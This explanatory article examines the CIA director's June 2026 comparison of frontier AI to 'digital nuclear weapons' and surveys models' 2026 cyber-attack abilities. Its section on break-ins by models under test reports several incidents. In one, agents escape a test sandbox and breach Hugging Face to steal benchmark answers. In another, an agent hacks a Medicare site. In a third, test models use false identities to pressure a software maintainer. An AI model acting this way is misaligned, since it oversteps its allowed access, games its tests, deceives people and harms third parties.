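# CIA director John Ratcliffe's comparison of frontier AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" (June 2026)

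## The speech at the AWS Summit on 30 June 2026

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told the AWS Summit in Washington that it would be fair to compare the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, runs the summit for its customers. At the time, the US government was restricting who could use the newest models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The news agency AFP reported the remark as a tacit defence of those restrictions.

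### The speaker and the occasion

The CIA is the US foreign intelligence service. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* lists its core missions as analysis, intelligence collection, counterintelligence (work against other countries' spies) and covert action ordered by the president. Ratcliffe has led the agency since January 2025. During Donald Trump's first term he was director of national intelligence, overseeing all the US intelligence agencies. In his opening statement for his Senate confirmation hearing, Ratcliffe (2025) spoke of what might be "the most challenging national security environment in our nation's history" and immediately turned to the Chinese Communist Party. He also promised to make the CIA less averse to risk, and The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* treats the AWS speech as a progress report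 on that promise.

Amazon describes the summit as a free three-day event for the public sector, which ran from 29 June to 1 July at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center. It is also a sales event. According to Insurance Journal (2026), AWS was the first major AI developer to agree to supply the CIA with secure cloud services, and at this summit it offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving more of their work onto its servers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the British government's chief technology officer, Sonia Patel, also spoke. The previous year's guest from the intelligence world was Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, and ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) records her conversation on stage. Ratcliffe was therefore addressing current and would-be suppliers, which partly explains why so much of the speech is about procurement.

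Ratcliffe rarely gives public speeches. "I don't speak publicly very often", he told the audience. This speech is his only entry in CIA's *Speeches and Transcripts*. The previous entry dates from September 2024, and eleven entries between April 2022 and that month concern his predecessor, William Burns. Amazon called the speech Ratcliffe's "first public remarks in office", which is not literally true. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026) lists him as a witness at an open House committee hearing on 19 March, and a photograph in Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek news report, shows him at a White House press conference on 6 April. Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) more accurately calls it his "first major public speech as director".

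### Basic terms and the events of June

Ratcliffe used the term "frontier AI models" without defining it. It means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Customers of the leading American companies normally don't receive the weights. They send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, which lets the company use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. An export control is a legal rule requiring a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person.

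On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model, Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June the US government used an export control to make Anthropic cut off access to both, after discovering loopholes in the safeguards, according to Lao Động's *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*. On 26 June the government let a group of approved American partners use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the White House had authorised. Ratcliffe spoke on 30 June, the same day Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models.

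### The course of the speech

The fullest record of the speech is the text "as prepared for delivery", which the CIA posted on 16 July as Ratcliffe's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The text begins with the Memorial Wall at CIA headquarters, where 141 stars represent officers who died in service, and Ratcliffe's advice to new recruits that they are there to do something, not to be somebody.

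He then recounted three recent operations. American special forces in Venezuela, using CIA intelligence, reached President Nicolás Maduro less than four minutes after landing. In June 2025 more than 120 US aircraft flew into and out of Iran in a strike on its nuclear facilities. The agency also helped find the crewman of an F-15E fighter that went down on Good Friday 2026, in what Ratcliffe called a "technology-enabled search that only CIA could pull off". He used these stories to introduce his general claim that the nation that makes the best use of technology "will determine the global future".

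Ratcliffe said that when he became director he had put emerging technologies "right up there with China" at the top of his list of priorities, and that eighteen months later only the pace of change was different. The prepared text doesn't mention China by name anywhere else. He said AI, quantum computing and biotechnology "are rewriting the reality of conflict". As an example, he cited an estimate that Russian recruits in Ukraine survive 20 to 35 minutes on average after reaching the battlefield, largely because of drones. Cheap drones are very different from frontier models, and the speech gives no comparable example of what a frontier model has done or could do in a war.

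Ratcliffe then said that adversaries "work to steal and manipulate America's advancements for their own ends". He did not name the adversaries or say what they had taken or how. He added that President Trump and his team were determined to prevent this and had "repeatedly turned to CIA" as a safeguard.

Ratcliffe then spent the longest part of the speech listing changes inside the agency: faster purchasing, a single office for dealing with companies, a directorate rebuilt around cybersecurity and data, and a higher rank for the unit that conducts cyber operations. He called the cyber unit a sword and the directorate a shield.

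Ratcliffe only then turned to AI as a subject in its own right. He argued that the CIA's wide adoption of AI was changing how the agency worked, and that this change was necessary because the spread of AI tools around the world would raise the stakes in the competition with America's adversaries. He made the nuclear comparison here, in one forty-word sentence, and did not develop it. He then admitted that he could not predict how fast AI would advance, promised to get the best tools to his officers, and warned against waiting for a "risk-free approach to emerging technology", since none exists. He said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct".

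Near the end of the speech, Ratcliffe said that officers would have to become as comfortable with lines of code as with human sources, but that good intelligence would still require judgement, "and only people can decide which path to follow". Officials in Washington had not settled how much AI should be allowed to decide. Insurance Journal noted that earlier in June the Pentagon had revised its principles for choosing battle targets so that AI could initiate an action while humans monitored it, where previously a human had taken the first step.

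### Two versions of the nuclear sentence

Ratcliffe's words on stage differ slightly from the version the CIA later posted. Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) has AFP's English quotation. *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, an article reprinted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, has a longer version that includes the words leading up to the comparison. The two wordings are below.

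| Part of the sentence | As prepared | As delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Ratcliffe had talked with | "many of the President's National Security and Economic advisors" | "many of the president's other national security and economic security advisors" |
| The subject of the talks | "we talked about the impact of these frontier AI models" | "we're talking about the impact of these frontier AI models" |
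| The judgement | "and that it would not be misplaced" | "It would be…", a break, then "not misplaced" |
| The comparison | "akin to digital nuclear weapons" | "akin to digital nuclear weapons" |

The comparison is the same in both, and equally cautious. Ratcliffe said it was "not misplaced" to describe the models' capabilities as akin to weapons. He did not call the models themselves weapons, as the headlines suggested.

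In the prepared text, the comparison is part of what Ratcliffe and the advisers talked about, but in the delivered version it starts a new sentence and sounds more like his own view. AFP's Portuguese article, which Estado de Minas' *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026) carries in full, may link the delivered version to those conversations too. Its quotation includes "como já mencionamos" ("as we have already mentioned"), perhaps where the English has an ellipsis, and AFP explains the remark as an allusion to his conversations with Trump's advisers. If that is right, the comparison was already in use among the president's advisers before Ratcliffe made it in public. The added word "other" also supports this reading, since he used it to count himself among the advisers.

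### Whether Ratcliffe was defending the restrictions

AFP's opening line gave the interpretation that made the speech news, describing the comparison as "a tacit defense of the Trump administration's recent hard line" on the release of the most advanced models. The line is available in English in an excerpt from TechOrbit's *مقارنة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالأسلحة النووية*, an Arabic-language page. The Portuguese article suggests the same interpretation by following Ratcliffe's words with the events of 12 and 26 June.

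The prepared text contains no such defence. Ratcliffe does not name any AI model in it, nor does he name Anthropic or OpenAI. The only companies he names are SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell, all as welcome partners. He does not mention export controls, licences, vetted customers or any limit on who may use a model. He comes closest in the passage about adversaries who steal American technology, but the remedies he lists there are the CIA's own reforms. Bursa's *Digital nuclear weapons*, a Romanian report, attributes to him the argument that AI's impact justifies unprecedented control over access to advanced models, but that argument does not appear in the prepared text.

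He could still have made the argument on stage, but neither a recording nor a verbatim transcript seems to be publicly available to check, although Gabbard's office published one for the 2025 summit. The posted text can still be compared with the lines that reporters quoted, and the differences are mostly small. Ratcliffe added "and asymmetric warfare" to the claim about the reality of conflict, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from AWS Summit 2026* (2026). FedScoop's quotation adds "in this country" after physical borders. In Insurance Journal's version, people decide "which is the right way to go" instead of which path to follow.

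According to Amazon, Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use the new AWS credits, but his prepared text does not mention the programme. If Amazon reported him correctly, he departed from his script at least once to say something of substance, so the prepared text cannot prove that he said nothing about the restrictions.

The press coverage makes it unlikely that Ratcliffe said much about the controls. Reporters would have wanted to quote an open defence of the month's most disputed AI policy, but none of these reports contains one. AFP also used the word "tacit", which its reporter would have had no reason to choose after hearing Ratcliffe defend the controls outright.

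AFP's reading is a reasonable inference from context. A member of Trump's cabinet invoked nuclear weapons, which states guard closely, while the government was holding back two companies' models, and he said the idea came from talks with the president's other advisers. But the speech fits another policy at least as well. Insurance Journal reported it alongside a recent memo in which Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI quickly, from a variety of providers, and to seek assurances that nobody would interrupt their access. The memo is much closer to what Ratcliffe spent his time on, and he used the comparison as a reason for the CIA to hurry. The two policies are compatible, since a government can want a powerful tool for itself and also want to keep it from others, but Ratcliffe argued only for adopting AI.

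Ratcliffe did not explain in June what the models and nuclear weapons have in common. He gave a reason for the comparison on 5 December 2026 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, in what PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026) called a "rare, wide-ranging interview". Enikos reports that he said developing nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped the international balance for decades, and argued that whoever wins the current technological race will lead the world.

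## What "digital nuclear weapons" could mean

Ratcliffe's comparison could rest on any of three features of nuclear weapons: they are enormously destructive, they gave a few countries lasting influence over the rest, and governments keep them out of private hands. Each would make the comparison a different claim about AI.

### The wording

Ratcliffe applied the comparison to the models' "capabilities". What a model can do depends on more than its weights, since someone using Mythos 5 could get help that Fable 5's safeguards would block. Ratcliffe did not say whether he meant what the models do for ordinary customers or what they could do with the safeguards removed. "Capability" also has a military sense, as in a country's "nuclear capability", which is its ability to field nuclear weapons. In that sense, his sentence would be about what a state gains from having the models.

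Ratcliffe also spoke of "these frontier AI models", although his prepared text does not mention frontier models before that point. He apparently expected the audience to know which ones he meant. On 30 June the obvious candidates were the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the government had been restricting, but he may have meant the current generation of models in general.

The phrase "akin to" doesn't specify how frontier AI models resemble digital nuclear weapons, and the word "digital" makes the comparison vaguer. Nobody has built a digital nuclear weapon, so listeners have to imagine one, perhaps as software that matters as much among computers as nuclear weapons do in war. AFP left "digital" out of its English headline, which Digital Journal carries. Enikos kept the word but explained to its Greek readers that the phrase does not refer to real nuclear weapons run by AI.

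Ratcliffe's phrase "not misplaced" means that the description is acceptable, which is weaker than saying that the models are as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Someone could agree with him just because the models resemble nuclear weapons in one respect. The double negative is also easy to mistranslate. A Chinese-language report of 2 July by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, rendered it as a claim that the capabilities would be comparable to digital nuclear weapons if someone used them improperly, a condition Ratcliffe did not state.

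Sputnik's headline also attributes the comparison to the White House, which goes further than Ratcliffe did. He mentioned conversations with "many" of the president's advisers, but he named none of them and did not say they had all agreed or that the comparison was official policy. Some were economic advisers, which may suggest that the talks covered competition between countries as well as weapons. This is weak evidence, because economic officials would also have joined a discussion of restrictions, since the Commerce Department runs most export controls on commercial technology.

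### Three readings

The comparison can mean three things:

- Destructive power: frontier models can do very great damage, or help people to do it.
- National advantage: the country that leads in frontier models gains lasting power over other countries.
- State control: frontier models are too dangerous for companies to release without the government's consent.

The claims about destructive power and national advantage concern matters of fact. The claim about state control is a policy judgement, and it needs some factual claim to support it.

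Any one of the three can hold without the others. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War gave their governments a great advantage, although reading an enemy's messages destroys nothing by itself. A very destructive technology that every country could copy within months would give no country a lasting lead. Governments also control things that do no direct damage. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, largely because foreign use would make American eavesdropping harder.

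### Destructive power

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. If the comparison is about destructive power and is taken literally, a frontier model would have to make harm on that scale possible, for instance by helping someone create a dangerous pathogen or shut down a country's electricity for weeks. A looser version would require only that attackers with a model could disable systems a country depends on faster than defenders could repair them.

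Either version also requires the model to enable damage that skilled attackers could not do without it, because otherwise the danger lies in their skill. Defenders' use of the models matters too, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them. A nuclear weapon protects against another nuclear weapon only by deterring its use.

Apart from the word "weapons" itself, the best support in Ratcliffe's own words is his passage on cyber defence. There he discussed attacks on critical infrastructure and warned that a country unable to protect its command-and-control systems may find its "adversaries in charge". That would be a catastrophe that computers alone could cause. But he said this while explaining why he had reorganised the CIA's cyber work, before he mentioned frontier models. His example of lethal technology, the "low-cost killing machines" over Ukraine,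 referred to drones.

Insurance Journal makes the destructive-power reading look stronger than it is. It reports that Ratcliffe likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" that are "rewriting the reality of conflict". In the prepared text, the two phrases are many paragraphs apart, and the second describes advances in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together. The Record reports that he emphasised both the potential of frontier models and the risk they pose, but in the prepared text he never describes a harm that a frontier model could cause. After making the comparison, he mentions risk only to argue that the CIA should accept some of it.

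The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, made the claim about destructive power more plainly on 5 December 2026, warning that the dangers of AI were real and could lead to widespread cyber disruption, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Unlike Ratcliffe's sentence, that warning identifies a kind of harm, so other people can check it against what the models do.

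### National advantage

This reading is true only if a lead in AI gives a country lasting power over others, through better weapons, better intelligence or a stronger economy. If rivals can match a new model within a few months, the leading country must keep renewing its lead, which is a weaker position than the comparison suggests.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the idea only in part. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. After that, both countries had to fear retaliation. The division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without lasted much longer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 wrote it into law by recognising five nuclear-weapon states. If AI followed the same course, there would be a small group of powerful countries rather than a single winner.

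Most of what Ratcliffe said around the comparison was about advantage over rivals, which does not depend on AI being able to destroy anything. In the sentence just before the comparison, he talked about competition with America's adversaries. Soon afterwards he called AI a field in which the CIA must excel because of its implications for "U.S. strategic advantage". He also said the agency must master new technology "better than our adversaries" and tied its performance to whether the United States would be "the dominant superpower in the world".

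Ratcliffe's December remarks at the Reagan National Defense Forum support the same reading, because the lesson he drew there from nuclear history was about lasting advantage, not destruction. Enikos also reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China in the most powerful models but that China had narrowed the gap in some areas. That gap matters much more if the comparison is about national advantage than if it is about how much damage a model can do.

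There is little evidence for the December remarks. Enikos gives them in Greek and credits the Associated Press (AP) for part of its account. But the AP story on the interview, as it appears in Lithuanian in BNS's *CŽA vadovas* (2026), doesn't mention AI models. Its closest passage is about computer chips. In the English version on the website of WGAU, an American radio station, Ratcliffe was vague about whether smugglers had taken advanced American chips into China. AP may have reported his remarks on AI in a separate story. Enikos's own explanation, which it does not attribute to Ratcliffe, is that the comparison concerns the strategic power a country can gain by controlling such technology.

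He could have had a different reason in mind in June, but the December explanation fits the June speech well and is the only one anyone has attributed to him.

### State control

The state-control reading requires the most assumptions. It assumes that the models are dangerous, either because of the damage they can do or because rivals could use them to catch up, and that the companies' own safeguards are inadequate. It also assumes that requiring government consent would make things safer, which it would not if officials cannot judge the models well or if people can get equally capable ones elsewhere. Scholars disagree about whether the nuclear comparison supports any of these assumptions.

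Nuclear weapons were simpler for governments to control. The US government built the first bombs itself, so no company ever had a finished weapon to release. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of bomb fuel and made weapon design information secret unless officials decided otherwise. Frontier models began as commercial products, and the government stepped in when companies were already selling them or ready to do so.

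Little that Ratcliffe said supports this reading. He said Trump's government was determined to stop adversaries from stealing American technology, and such a government might well want a say over who can use a model. But theft is a security problem, and a company can guard a model's weights closely while releasing the model to the public. After the comparison, Ratcliffe also said "We have to move fast", which fits poorly with a case for holding models back.

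The main support comes from the timing. Gestión's *Modelos más avanzados de IA son "armas nucleares digitales"* (2026), a Peruvian newspaper's version of the AFP story, introduces the remark by saying that Trump's government had just made a sharp turn in its AI policy on national security grounds. The article that UNDEF reprinted also calls AI and nuclear weapons two strategic assets that require control, and explains the export controls as a way to stop adversaries from stealing or manipulating the models. Ratcliffe did speak of stealing and manipulating, but the article added the link to export controls. In this version, the government should restrict the models to protect a national advantage, because they are valuable and rivals want them.

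### Earlier comparisons with nuclear arms

Michael Hayden, who led the CIA from 2006 to 2009, compared software to the atomic bomb before Ratcliffe did. He said that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010, had "the whiff of August 1945". He meant that somebody had used a new kind of weapon for the first time and that others would follow. He can't have meant that Stuxnet was as destructive as an atomic bomb, because it destroyed perhaps a thousand machines and killed nobody. His comparison is closest to the destructive-power reading, but it is about precedent.

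In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". This is the most extreme form of the destructive-power reading. The statement also covers the danger that people might lose control of the AI systems themselves. Ratcliffe did not raise this danger, and a bomb cannot escape its owner's control in a comparable way.

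In the same month, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, about future AI systems far more capable than those that existed then. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear facilities) for efforts to build such systems. The new body would be able to inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment. This is a version of the state-control reading, with an international authority in place of a national government. The three also wanted companies to be free to develop less capable models without such regulation.

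The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the nuclear comparison to argue that the United States should race to build advanced AI first. Its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would also use public money, but the government would give AI companies long-term contracts and funding and leave much of the work to them.

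Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a nuclear comparison that involved both national advantage and state control at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and he asked the government to use export controls to restrict China's supply. Five months later, the government applied an export control to Anthropic's models.

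## What frontier models could do to computer systems in 2026

If Ratcliffe's comparison is about destructive power, the word "digital" suggests attacks on computers. Frontier models quickly got better at such attacks in 2026. By September, the best models could find unknown flaws in a browser or an operating system and build working attacks from them without human help. The known incidents did little damage, so the claim about destructive power depends mostly on what the models could do if other people used them or if they were used against other targets.

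### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, for instance to read private files or take over the machine. Writing an exploit is often harder than finding the vulnerability. Browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, so a single flaw may only crash a program, and a full attack usually has to combine several flaws.

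Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts than about its skill at finding flaws.

One of Anthropic's tests measured how well models exploit flaws, separately from how well they find them. Researchers gave Mythos Preview and an older model, Opus 4.6, the same flaws in part of the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview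 produced 181 working exploits. It also reports that people with no security training could ask the model to look for flaws overnight.

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited both attack and defence. A model that does their work cheaply helps both sides, but not equally at every stage. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. A model can't do much about that last step if, for example, a hospital installs updates only twice a year.

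That delay matters because many attacks use flaws that are already public. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an N-day is one they have disclosed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that N-days cause a large share of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix shows attackers where the mistake was. If a model can quickly turn a fix into an exploit, users have less time to update.

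### Scores in tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of cyber test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In cyber ranges, it attacks a simulated network, starting with access that an intruder would first have to gain. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment.

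Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the company range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, getting stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both.

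For later OpenAI models, the best outside evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the testing. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation restricted in June. The targets were current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI also compared the two models on 22 programs resembling those in its own internal systems and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

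| Model | Tester | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | AI Security Institute | Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 73% success |
| Mythos Preview (April) | AI Security Institute | Company range | 3 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | AI Security Institute | Company range | 6 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | AI Security Institute | Industrial range | 3 of 10 runs |
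| GPT-5.5 (May) | AI Security Institute | Company range | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 challenges |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Programs like its internal ones | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Programs like its internal ones | 10 of 22 |

The institute's ranges were easier than most real networks. They had no staff watching for intruders and little security software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not tell how the model would do against strong defences. But the tests also understate the danger in one way, because the models' results were still improving when they reached the institute's limit on how much text they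 could process per run, and an attacker with more money could let them process more.

The institute also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so this test can no longer measure how capable such a model is.

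OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber ability that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only "High". A model qualifies as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" systems have protections beyond the usual ones.

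OpenAI's main evidence came from trials in which its experts watched Astra for safety but gave it no hints. Astra spent 29 hours building an attack on a widely used browser, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Astra then spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the public version. In a separate trial, it started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

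Irregular's results are less alarming on this point. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's top difficulty level. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest setting with up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, which may explain part of the difference. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI describes only two hardened targets in detail, which is little public evidence for the word "many".

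Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection. Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. In an attack on a bank or a power company, where people monitor the network, avoiding detection could matter as much as finding a security flaw.

High scores can also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects some of them were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI then tested Astra on flaws that became public after its training data ended. It still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unreported flaws.

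Much less evidence is public about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". It also said that Fable 5's safeguards kept this ability from ordinary users, even after Amazon researchers found the partial way around them that led to the June restrictions. Ratcliffe may have seen classified test results. Among the published results, the Mythos Preview scores are the best guide to what he could have known, since OpenAI released Astra two months after the speech.

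### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a US government competition to choose new standards. Experts had already examined it for two years. Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

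The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to break. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised it on organising its work.

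In a separate project, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form uses 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and an attacker would still need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted with the same key, more than anyone could obtain. The model found the method in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

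Neither result affected a system in use. Human researchers had done more damage to another candidate, SIKE, in 2022, when they broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result is better evidence of where the models' ability is heading than of harm done. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research.

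### Break-ins by models under test

On 19 June 2026, eleven days before Ratcliffe's speech, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. This one was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it got into the Medicare site and took public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

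OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs, and its security team had a record of it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about it on 10 September. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Ratcliffe is therefore very unlikely to have known of the breach in June.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent may also have compromised three other government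 systems.

A more serious break-in followed in July. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, both with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking problems. The models used a zero-day to break out of the test environment, reached the internet and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the answers. OpenAI (2026), which took responsibility for the attack, said the models then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers from its main database.

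Hugging Face had already noticed and stopped the intruder, largely with its own AI tools. The models had reached a limited set of internal data and several passwords or keys, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and took it as proof that the abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems.

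In the same month, the AI Security Institute discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

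Nobody had told the models to attack these targets. Their developers or testers were running them with weaker safeguards than the public versions have, and the models broke in or deceived people because it helped them finish a task. These cases provide less evidence about the danger Ratcliffe's listeners probably had in mind, a hostile government or criminal group deliberately using a model to attack.

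### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic responded to the danger of Mythos Preview by starting Project Glasswing, which let companies and the maintainers of important software use the model to look for flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic said the aim was to give defenders a "durable advantage". The project soon added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

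By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, but it knew of only 97 fixes. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

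That is a repair rate of about 6%, but the count came only six weeks or so after the project began, and many maintainers would have had little time to respond. The Cloud Security Alliance also calculated a rate below 1%, which is misleading because it compares the 97 fixes, which came only from Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects, with all ten thousand flaws, including those the partners found. Anthropic accepted that the slow part of the work was now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and it promised to shift its support toward checking and fixing.

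The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He had a point about other models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, and that the defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected. But if several companies have models with this skill, the danger is greater and the case for quick repairs is stronger.

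Organisations with the fewest security staff may be the slowest to benefit from defensive tools. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to these tools, and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies could volunteer to help find flaws and distribute fixes. A successful attack on a hospital or utility could delay an operation or cut off water.

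### The harm compared with a nuclear weapon

The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people. The published accounts of the HAWK attack, the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins and the British tests report no deaths or injuries.

Human attackers have done more damage than that. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. A 2024 attack on a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals contributed to a patient's death. The first two attacks came years before any model could break into a network on its own, so models add to the danger mainly by letting more people attempt such attacks or letting skilled attackers carry them out more often. Far fewer people died as a result of all these attacks combined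 than would die in a nuclear explosion.

The two are closer in speed. A nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. Astra needed many hours to build its browser attack, but copying a finished exploit takes almost no effort, and NotPetya spread around the world within hours of its release.

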